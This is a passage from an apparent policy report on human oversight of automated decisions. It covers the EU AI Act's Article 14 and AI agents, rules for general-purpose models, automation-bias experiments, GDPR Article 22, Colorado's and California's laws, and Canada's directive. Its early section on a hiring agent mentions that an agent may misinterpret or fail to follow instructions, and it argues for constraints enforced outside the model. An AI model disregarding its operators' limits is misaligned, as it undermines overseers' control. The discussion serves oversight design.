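Article 14 assumes that a person can follow what a system is doing and stop it in time. That is realistic for a ranked list of job applicants, which has no effect until a recruiter uses it, but less so for an AI agent, which takes a series of actions toward a goal with little supervision.

Suppose the chain replaces its tool with an agent that reads applications, writes to applicants, books interviews and sends rejections. If the agent deals with one application every three seconds and a recruiter needs five minutes to notice a fault and press the stop button, the agent will have dealt with another 100 people. Stopping the agent will not undo the rejections it has already sent. It is also unclear what a "safe state" would be when half the applicants have interviews and the rest are waiting to hear.

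If the chain made the agent ask permission before every action, a recruiter facing hundreds of requests an hour would soon approve them without reading. Setting limits before the agent acts, which Baum and Laux call anticipatory involvement, is more promising. Recital 73 in the Act's preamble, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, already calls for "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself" where appropriate. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, and Article 14 itself requires oversight to match a system's autonomy.

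For the hiring agent, the provider could cap the number of messages per hour and make the agent pause if it starts rejecting one group unusually often. The agent could draft rejections for a recruiter, who would approve them in batches and read a sample closely. The constraint should also be enforced outside the model. Withholding the password to the email account is a much stronger safeguard than instructing the agent not to send rejections, because the agent may misinterpret or fail to follow the instruction.

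Limits of this kind only cover dangers that somebody foresaw. The agent could respect all of them and still treat people unfairly, for instance by favouring some of them for the earliest interviews, so somebody would still have to study the logs afterwards.

It is also unclear who should set the agent's limits. The provider assesses the agent before sale, but the employer decides which accounts and databases to connect it to. An agent that can only read CVs can do much less harm than the same agent connected to the payroll. Granting that access is in effect a new deployment decision, and the Act will often leave it to whoever configures the software, unless the change is large enough to make the employer a provider.

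The European Commission's draft guidelines treat linked actions that together serve a high-risk purpose as a single system, which would at least stop companies from dividing an agent's work into steps that look harmless. The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14. They mention "Agentic AI" in a list of codes that certification bodies use to describe their expertise.

### General-purpose models with systemic risk

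Separate rules cover the models on which such agents run. A general-purpose model has no single intended purpose, so the Act cannot classify it by use, as it does a hiring tool. Instead, the Act singles out models that pose "systemic risk". Their capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and they could therefore significantly affect the EU market or cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

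The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate of the total is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and *D* is the number of tokens, the fragments of text it learns from. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10²⁵ and pass it. The developer can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite the number, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it.

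The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their training runs, so they will often have to do this months before release. They must also reduce systemic risks, protect the model against theft, report serious incidents and evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

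The Act requires developers to notify the AI Office, but not to send it a safety report before release. That report is part of a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which most leading Western developers signed, although Meta refused. Signatories must adopt a safety framework at least two weeks before they release their first such model and give it to the AI Office within five business days of adoption. They also prepare a report on each model's risks and safeguards, which should reach the office by the day of release. If the office considers a developer to be acting in good faith, the full report can follow up to 15 business days after release, as long as the developer sends an interim version at once.

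The code also makes developers allocate responsibility inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a study of this commitment, identifies four roles: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the arrangements work. The safety framework must describe who has each role. This should help the AI Office find the responsible people, which is one remedy for Bovens's problem of many hands. The commitment does not oblige any of them to justify a release in public. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

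Developers that don't sign must show the AI Office that they comply in some other way. Signing does not prove compliance, because only following a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. The Commission had not yet requested such a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's note.

Like the American state laws on frontier models, the Act does not make a developer wait for approval. The Commission can demand documents, run its own evaluation of a model, and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but there is no practical way to recall copies of a model it has published for anyone to download.

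## Experiments on whether human overseers catch errors

Article 14 of the AI Act is based on the assumption that a prepared person with the power to override a system will notice when it goes wrong. Experiments with recruiters, bankers and doctors mostly cast doubt on this assumption, although some ways of organising the work produce better results than others.

### Where the criticism began

In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car in Arizona killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The Parliament Magazine reports that the car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes and alerted the driver 0.2 seconds before the collision. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, but the driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment.

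*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) opens with this crash and introduces the term "moral crumple zone", which Kandikatla and Radeljić borrow. The term describes an operator who takes the blame despite having had little control over the technology, and so protects the technology the way a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

One of Elish's main cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators shut off emergency pumps because they thought too much water was flowing. The control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also ignored a recurring problem with clogged filters. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but argues that blaming them hides the part played by designers, managers and regulators.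 Blaming only the driver for the Uber crash similarly hides the company's part. The driver was at fault for looking away, but the company had chosen to rely on one person to watch a car that usually needed no help, which people are bad at doing.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) reviewed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and other policy texts. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, fourteen stressed that officials keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining it precisely. Green found little evidence that any of these approaches protects people, because officials often accept an algorithm's bad advice and override its good advice.

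Green's second criticism is that oversight rules make flawed systems look safe and shift the blame to their operators. When Detroit police arrested an innocent man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "a horrible investigation", although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose such a system should answer for it. He also cites one piece of contrary evidence, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

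### Recruiters and bankers in Italy and Germany

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment on hiring and lending, two uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk. The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 units of experimental money, worth €4.30. The loan tripled in value, and the applicant then decided how much to repay.

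The researchers used these results to train models that predicted who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and an interview score. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it strongly favoured men and slightly favoured Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of twelve pairs. The recruiters chose people to hire to do sums, and the bankers chose people to lend money to. About a third made their choices without help from a model. The others saw one of the models' grades for each applicant and an explanation of how each characteristic had affected the grade. The researchers told them whether relying on their model could lead them to discriminate, and paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants performed.

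| Average result | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bankers' choices: units repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| If they had followed the AI | – | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| Recruiters' choices: correct sums | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| If they had followed the AI | – | 61.2 | 64.8 |

The professionals did no better with an AI than without one, and those who worked alone did about as well as chance. Those with an AI followed even its strongest recommendations only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

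This reluctance did not protect applicants from discrimination. Professionals working alone slightly favoured women, choosing the woman in about 54% of otherwise equal pairs. The fair AI removed that preference, and the conference paper reports that the generic AI turned it into discrimination against women. The detailed analysis in the full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), qualifies this finding, as the clear reversal is among male professionals. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians. The fair AI did not stop German professionals from favouring Germans.

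The professionals followed the discriminatory AI as readily as the fair one and rated it just as fair. The discriminatory AI had a weak influence on any single choice, but always in the same direction. This influence can be measured across thousands of decisions, but a recruiter who looks at a dozen pairs is unlikely to notice it.

Interviews with thirteen of the participants help explain the results. The interviewees generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. "A bank is there to make money, not to help people," said one banker. This poses a difficulty for the AI Act, which has the employer choose the overseer and relies on that person to protect applicants from the employer's system. Many interviewees also thought they could judge an applicant's circumstances better than an AI. They wanted guidance on when to override it and feedback on whether their decisions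 had been right.

The experiment is weaker evidence about accuracy than about discrimination. Recruiters do not normally hire people to add up numbers, and in the experiment they could not interview applicants. The researchers also trained and tested the models on the same 528 applicants, so the table probably overstates the AI's performance.

### What helps people notice mistakes

Doctors often follow AI suggestions that are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists,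 the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

A 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, also found that medical training protects against automation bias. The odds of the bias were about 91% lower at the higher training level, but the study included only about 20 trainee radiologists, so the true effect could be much smaller.

Training people to use AI seems less reliable. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with doctors who had completed 20 hours of AI training. Those who received advice with planted errors scored about 14 percentage points lower than those who received correct advice. The errors therefore still misled trained doctors, but the trial did not include untrained doctors, so it could not show whether the training had helped a little.

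Explanations also do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review. Showing people arguments for both possible answers may work better. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people who saw both did better in the cases where the AI was wrong, but no better overall.

Extra time helps overseers only if they use it to look for evidence that the AI is wrong. In the second study in *Confirmation bias*, participants researched the AI's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Heavy workloads are still a danger because people defer more when an answer is harder to check, and a recruiter with ten seconds per application has no time to check.

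A more promising method is to have people make their own judgement before they see the AI's. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) had 50 doctors assess a patient with chest pain and then reconsider with help from GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% when the patient was a white man and from 63% to 80% when she was a black woman. No group saw the AI's advice first, so the trial cannot show how much the order mattered. The method also loses much of the time that AI is supposed to save. DWP's caseworkers work under an extreme version of this method, because they never see the model's score.

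A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, the standard summary of earlier research, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The latter difference was small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Wilson, Swana and colleagues point out in *Humanwashing* (2026) that combining the two reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it where it was not. Human involvement may therefore become less useful as AI improves.

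In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%. The model alone did much better than either group. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial that found a modest improvement, and other work suggesting larger benefits from AI training or from workflows built for collaboration. Its own simulation still found signs of over-reliance.

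### An overseer who adds errors

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 cases and gets 100 of them wrong. An overseer catches 30% of the errors but also wrongly overturns 5% of the 900 correct decisions. The overseer corrects 30 errors and adds 45, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 100 to 115.

In general, an overseer reduces the number of errors only if

*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*,

where *e* is the AI's error rate, *d* is the share of errors the overseer corrects, and *f* is the share of correct decisions the overseer wrongly overturns. With an error rate of 10%, the overseer must be more than nine times as likely to overturn a wrong decision as a correct one. Here the ratio is only six.

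The same overseer would be useful with a worse system. If the AI got 200 cases wrong, the overseer would correct 60 and add 40, leaving 180 errors. If the provider then reduced the AI's errors to ten, the overseer would correct three and add about 50, leaving about 57. A test of human oversight can therefore become outdated when the software improves, even if the staff are as careful as before.

But some errors do more harm than others. Suppose all 1,000 decisions are refusals of a benefit, and the overseer correctly reverses 30 of them and wrongly reverses 45. If a wrongful refusal does more than one and a half times as much harm as a wrongful payment, the overseer reduces the total harm even though the number of errors rises. Legislators should therefore not judge human oversight by the total error rate alone.

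### Requiring proof before deployment

Green proposes that a government agency should have to justify a high-stakes algorithm and produce evidence that people can oversee it as planned before using it. The agency would publish its report and need approval from the public or a democratically accountable body. Developers would first run cheap experiments with ordinary people, then test professionals in a laboratory. The agency would keep monitoring the system after launch. The proposal puts responsibility on the people who decide to deploy the system.

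A checklist is a much weaker requirement. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) lists questions about Article 14 for providers and employers, such as what design choices they made to reduce automation bias and whether overseers can adjust rankings. A company could answer them all without measuring how many errors its overseers catch. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* warns that without testable standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant.

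An agency could get better evidence by giving 20 caseworkers 50 old cases each, with the AI's recommendations attached and a normal amount of time to decide. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were wrong and the caseworkers caught 30 of them, the true detection rate would probably be between 21% and 39%, or in a somewhat wider range if caseworkers differ a lot in how many errors they catch. At ten minutes per case, this would take only about 167 hours of staff time. A second group should decide the same cases without AI, as in the Joint Research Centre's experiment, so the agency can tell whether the new arrangement is better than the old one.

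People may be unusually careful when they know someone is testing them. Airports deal with this by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check during normal work. An agency could plant false recommendations after launching an AI system, as long as it corrected the results before they affected anyone. Someone outside the agency should choose the planted errors, since the agency would be tempted to choose easy ones.

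A harder problem for these experiments is that the right answer may be unknown. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, ask whether the provider's interpretation of fairness in hiring would bind an employer's overseer. They conclude that for now only expert testimony can prove that automation bias has occurred. An employer can still test for some kinds of discrimination without knowing who the best applicant is, by giving overseers pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's gender. In a benefits system, experienced officials can usually agree on what the rules require.

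To limit the burden, a law could require such tests only for high-stakes systems and after substantial changes, and let several employers share the results if they use the same tool in similar conditions. The law would also have to specify what happens when oversight fails the test. The agency should have to improve the system, reorganise the work or keep its existing procedure, because letting it remove the overseer would reward it for failing.

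### Dignity, contestation and responsibility

Defenders of human oversight can reply that it has purposes besides accuracy. Someone who loses a benefit may want to explain their situation to a person who can understand it, argue against the decision, and know who is responsible for it. A procedure with 115 errors might be more respectful than one with 100 errors in which nobody listens to the people affected.

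Dignity and responsibility are good reasons to give people meaningful human review, but they do little to justify an overseer who has no contact with the people affected. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment never spoke to the applicants, and a recruiter who approves a ranking without contacting anyone on it does nothing for a rejected applicant's dignity. Naming someone as responsible for decisions they had no real power to change does not serve responsibility either, and Elish criticises this practice.

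An agency that defends its overseers on these grounds can also support that defense with evidence by publishing how many people asked for a review, how long they waited, whether they could speak to the reviewer and how often the reviewer changed the decision. A reviewer who almost never changes a decision may be working with a very accurate system or may not be paying attention, and planting a few errors would help to show which.

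## GDPR and Colorado: deciding when a machine has made the decision

A law that grants a right to human review has to specify how much a machine must contribute to a decision before that right applies. Suppose a recruiter has 3,000 applications for shop jobs, and software gives each applicant a match score from 0 to 100. The recruiter opens the file of a woman who scored 41, glances at it and rejects her. Under the EU's GDPR, her right to a review depends on whether the software alone made the decision, while in Colorado it depends on whether the score influenced the decision.

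### Europe: "solely automated"

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example. An employer may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or if the applicant explicitly consents. An employer that relies on contract or consent must at least let the applicant obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the result.

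If the recruiter's glance counts as human involvement, the applicant has none of these rights. The European data protection authorities reject that reading in their guidelines, which call for a review of all the relevant data by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. But the guidelines are not binding and set no minimum time for the review. Under this test, Article 22 does not apply if the recruiter reads every file properly, so an applicant whom the recruiter has misjudged cannot use it to get another review.

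The Court of Justice extended Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. When she asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA described its method only in general terms. It called the details a trade secret and argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The judges held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the woman would have had no protection, because the bank could not explain the score and SCHUFA would not have been required to.

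The court did not say how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the score to count as an automated decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. Frequent agreement between scores and decisions is an uncertain test, however, because it may only mean that the software is good. SCHUFA scored people on its own account, whereas recruitment software often processes applications on the employer's behalf, in which case the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection.

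### Uber's fraud team

Dutch courts had to decide how much human involvement is enough after Uber closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal. Its software had detected signs of fraud. Uber said that specialist staff investigated such cases and that at least two had to agree before it closed an account. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this and ruled that Article 22 did not apply.

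The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023. It held that Uber had not shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber had not spoken to the drivers before dismissing them or explained the employees' qualifications. The lower court had accepted a description of the review, but the appeal judges wanted proof. Only Uber could have supplied that proof, so the appeal court's approach seems right.

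For platform workers, a separate EU directive has since settled most of the dispute over when a machine has made a decision. It requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

Article 22 has not changed. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as a list of situations in which companies may make solely automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat automation as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision. The proposal is separate from the AI Act amendments of July 2026 and is still pending.

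The GDPR also imposes a duty before deployment, whether or not decisions are "solely" automated. Article 35 requires an impact assessment before an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The employer would have to assess the scoring tool even if a recruiter read every application. If a high risk remained, the employer would have to consult the data protection authority before going ahead. It would not have to publish anything. German employees have stronger protection, because an employer needs the works council's consent to its guidelines for selecting staff, including guidelines drawn up with AI.

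### Colorado's first law and its repeal

Colorado's 2024 act, Senate Bill 24-205, regulated both individual decisions and the choice to use AI in making them. It covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a consequential decision. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful differences in treatment or outcome. Most deployers also had to run a risk management programme and assess the impact of each system, repeating the assessment every year and after substantial changes.

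An employer would have described the tool's purpose, benefits, discrimination risks and oversight arrangements in the assessment. The act did not specify whether the employer had to complete the first assessment before deploying the tool. The Attorney General could request the assessment but the public could not, so it would have given a regulator reasons for the deployment without requiring the employer to defend it publicly.

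None of this took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed the act with reservations, including that it regulated the results of using AI regardless of intent. According to the law firm Ogletree Deakins, Polis publicly asked legislators to revisit the act, they repeatedly deadlocked, and a working group convened in autumn 2025 produced most of the eventual replacement. Legislators had postponed the start from February to June 2026. According to the compliance company KPA, a federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April 2026, after Elon Musk's company xAI sued and the US Justice Department filed a complaint against the law.

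Senators then introduced Senate Bill 26-189 on 1 May and gave it final approval on 12 May, according to the official record, Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). The bill passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6. Polis signed it on 14 May, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

The parts that legislators dropped include the duty of reasonable care, the risk programmes and the impact assessments, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Most of what remains in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies after a decision is made.

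| Duty or right | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped, though ordinary discrimination law still applies |
| Risk management programme | Most deployers | Dropped |
| Impact assessment | Most deployers | Dropped |
| Information from developer to deployer | Required | Required, including known limitations and instructions for human review |
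| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required, but a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Required | Required within 30 days |
| Correction of wrong personal data | Available | Available, but not for opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review of an adverse decision | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |

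The 2026 act is broader than the 2024 act in one respect, because it has no general exemption for small organisations. The 2024 act exempted many deployers with fewer than 50 employees from the programme and assessment. But many health care organisations are exempt from most of the 2026 act except when they hire, and insurers comply with it if they follow a separate insurance statute. The 2026 act also excludes various fraud prevention activities, so a model like the one DWP uses for benefit advances might not be covered.

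### What the reviewer must do

The Colorado General Assembly defined meaningful human review in more detail than the GDPR does. The deployer must designate a reviewer who has "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision, "is trained to conduct the review", "considers relevant, available primary evidence" and "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's intended use and limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the main factors that produced it, but the developer does not have to reveal source code or other trade secrets.

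For the applicant who scored 41, primary evidence would mean her application and perhaps a conversation with her, not a summary by the software. The definition sets no minimum time for the review, although a reviewer with ten seconds could hardly meet the other conditions. Its best requirement is that the reviewer not default to the software's output, but that is also the hardest to check.

The time needed for such reviews depends on how many people ask for one. If the employer rejects 2,970 of its 3,000 applicants, 5% of those rejected request a review, and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviewers need about 50 hours. Most large employers can afford that much staff time, and it would be hard to call the expense commercially unreasonable. The other 95% of rejected applicants would get no review.

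A review of one application will rarely reveal that the software marks women down by a few points. The applicant can learn the tool's name, version, developer and sources of data, but the act gives her no right to see how its scores differ between men and women. The employer would have had to consider those differences in the impact assessment. The 2026 act preserves claims under Colorado's discrimination law, but a claimant would have to find the pattern from outside the company.

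Legislators did improve one part of the law, its rules on liability. In a discrimination case over a covered system, courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, and contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination are generally void. Britain's human rights committee complained about developers using such terms. The Colorado rule protects an employer that uses the tool as its developer intended, but not one that repurposes it.

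### A score that somebody has seen

The new act applies when a system's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", which in ordinary legal usage means more than trivial, and must affect the outcome. Legislators let the Attorney General clarify this by rule.

In August 2026, Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two definitions of a de minimis factor. The first included only factors with a "trifling, trivial, or incidental impact." The second included any factor that was "not a substantial factor" in the decision, which might be true if other information played a significantly larger role. If the recruiter rejected the woman mainly because she could not work weekends, but the low score also counted against her, the law would cover her case under the first definition but might not under the second.

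The department chose the second option for its October draft. That choice exempts some scores that have a real but secondary effect, and it is hard to reconcile with the statute. Legislators had replaced the 2024 act's "substantial factor" with "non-de minimis factor", but the draft restored the older, higher threshold through a definition. A court might decide that the department had narrowed the law too far.

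Employers have to work harder to use that escape, because the rules the Attorney General adopted on 19 November presume that a score has influenced a decision. *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes the adopted Rule 6.2, under which the presumption covers a score, rank or recommendation about a person that is "reviewed by the Deployer before or during the decision-making process", so it applies if the recruiter saw the score of 41.

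The employer can rebut the presumption with evidence. By Staney's account, it can show that the recruiter independently reviewed substantial other information, had the time reasonably needed to do so, and had the authority and subject knowledge to decide. It can also point to a decision that went against the output. In one official example, a hiring manager looks at work samples, interviews every candidate and sees their scores. The presumption still applies, but the manager can probably rebut it with evidence of the review. A manager who looks only at a ranked list and hires the top name cannot rebut the presumption.

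This wording appears broader than the drafts. In the August draft, the presumption arose only if the decision also matched the output. Under the adopted text, the employer seems to have to prove a mismatch instead.

California's privacy regulations, which also apply to these decisions from 1 January 2027, set a much higher threshold. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), they cover technology only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. The technology is not covered if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision.

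| What the recruiter does | GDPR Article 22 | Colorado | California's privacy regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lets the software reject everyone below 50 | Applies | Covered | Covered |
| Sees the score, glances at the file and rejects | Applies if the glance is a token gesture | Presumed covered, and hard to rebut | Covered, unless the glance amounts to real analysis |
| Sees the score, reads the file and interviews the applicant | Probably does not apply | Presumed covered, but the employer can probably rebut it | Not covered |
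| Decides without the score, which nobody has used to sort the files | Does not apply | Not covered | Not covered |

California's regulations also apply only to businesses above certain sizes. Even a covered employer may not have to offer an opt-out or a human appeal if it uses the tool only to assess applicants' ability to do the job and the tool works without unlawful discrimination.

### The dispute over the presumption

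The strongest criticism came from business groups before the department adopted the rules. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) argued in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* that the October draft "conflates correlation with causation". The Chamber said a trained recruiter who independently reached the same conclusion as the software would trigger the presumption, so the rule would penalise accuracy and discourage employers from conducting human reviews. It asked the department to drop the test of consistency with the outcome and to allow at least a year between the final rules and the first obligations, or provide some other relief from immediate enforcement. CCIA (2026), a technology trade group, had complained in July that Colorado's threshold was far lower than California's and could disrupt routine business.

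The Chamber was right that agreement does not prove influence, but the presumption only determines who has to produce evidence about whether the law applies. It does not establish that the employer discriminated or that the rejection was wrong. The applicant cannot show how long the recruiter spent on her file, whereas the employer can keep a record. In the experiment with recruiters described earlier, AI advice shifted choices weakly but consistently, so a recruiter may sincerely believe that the score made no difference and be mistaken.

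A more practical worry is that employers will produce paperwork instead of better reviews. If the recruiter spends 30 seconds recording a reason for each of the 3,000 decisions, that adds 25 hours, and most of the notes could be a stock sentence supplied by software. The Attorney General would learn more from the log of how long each file was open. Employers would do better to hide the score until the recruiter has recorded a judgement. The first of the two August definitions listed this as evidence against influence, and it would help the applicant as well as the employer's legal position.

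Consumer and privacy groups pushed in the other direction. EPIC's *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Acts* (2026), written with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, welcomed the department's use of its rule-making power, and in October the same groups urged it to strengthen the rules. A broad threshold matters more to civil-rights advocates now than it did under the 2024 act, because an applicant outside it gets no explanation or review and can no longer rely on an impact assessment.

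The adopted rules do strengthen the review itself. According to Staney, the employer must confirm a request within 10 days and finish the review within 45, and AI "may not assist" the reviewer. That ban stops employers from using one model to approve another's output, though it may also rule out harmless uses such as translating an applicant's documents. The rules reach well beyond hiring. PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that they expressly count both activities as financial services.

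### Dismissal in California

Unions have focused on people who already have jobs. California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026, covers automated discipline and dismissal, so it would not help the rejected applicant. Newsom vetoed a broader predecessor, SB 7, in October 2025, objecting that its notice requirements would burden even businesses using harmless tools.

SB 7 would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relied primarily on the system's output, a person would have had to check that output and gather other relevant information. State Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 7, later wrote SB 947. As introduced, that bill also prohibited sole reliance on software and required a person to investigate independently.

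The California Labor Federation, which backed SB 7, argued that nobody should be fired by software without a person looking into the facts. Uber's drivers made a similar complaint. Employers answer that automated systems can be more consistent than supervisors and that investigating every case slows responses to theft or danger. An employer could address the concern about delay by suspending the worker with pay during the investigation.

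There is good reason to require human involvement earlier for a dismissal than for a rejected application. A dismissed worker loses an income at once and may wait weeks for a review, and employers usually dismiss far fewer people than they reject. Colorado's review on request is a reasonable way to limit the work when 3,000 people apply for 30 jobs, but it would be a poor substitute for an investigation before a dismissal.

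### Who can enforce these rights

Under the GDPR, an applicant can complain to a data protection authority, sue the employer and claim compensation. The authority can fine a company that breaches Article 22 up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In 2025 Hamburg's authority fined a financial company about €492,000 after software refused credit card applications and the company did not properly explain the refusals to customers who asked.

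Only the Attorney General can enforce Colorado's 2026 act. If an employer refuses an applicant a review, the applicant can complain to the Attorney General but cannot sue for the review itself. Until 2030, the Attorney General must normally give a company 60 days to correct a violation that can be corrected, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The Colorado General Assembly gave the Attorney General's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. With so little money, the department will depend heavily on complaints and on employers keeping honest records.

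Enforcement may also start late. Staney reports that a court order in xAI's case delays it until two weeks after the judge rules, although KPA believes the order against the 2024 act lost its immediate practical effect when the act was repealed. The rules had been adopted but were not yet final in early December.

From January 2028 the Attorney General must report to legislators each year on how many cases the department has brought and how many companies used the 60 days to fix a violation. The act repeals both the reporting duty and the 60-day period on 1 January 2030, so legislators will receive two reports unless they extend the duty.

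## Canada: scoring a government system's impact before it is used

Canada has required impact assessments from federal departments since April 2020 and makes departments publish the results, whereas Colorado dropped its assessments before any employer had to complete one. Canada's requirement comes from the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, introduced in 2019. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to make senior officials more accountable, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

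A department must answer a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before it uses a system. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines whether a person must make the final decision about each applicant and how senior an official must approve the system.

### Which systems the directive covers

The directive binds about 97 federal institutions, according to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*. It covers technology that makes or supports decisions affecting someone's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as decisions on benefits, entry to Canada or government jobs. A system that only shows an officer a score, summary or recommendation is covered, even if the officer makes the final decision. Article 22 of the GDPR is much narrower. A Canadian version of DWP's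 model for benefit advances would need an assessment even though caseworkers decide on the flagged requests.

The directive also covers pilots that affect real people, so under it DWP could not have delayed the assessment by calling its model "test and learn". A department must update the assessment if it upgrades what the system can do or uses it on a new group of people, but not if it retrains a model without significantly changing how the model works.

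The directive does not cover software that only performs calculations or applies rules that leave no room for judgement. Robodebt would have been difficult to classify, because the directive covers matching data from several sources for an officer, but a department that regarded income averaging as plain arithmetic would probably have claimed the exclusion.

Some large users of automation are exempt from the directive. The Canada Revenue Agency, which collects taxes and pays several benefits, is exempt because of its founding statute. The armed forces and national security systems are also exempt, although the guide encourages departments to comply as far as security allows. A department that cannot meet a requirement can ask an internal government board for an exception.

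### What the questionnaire asks

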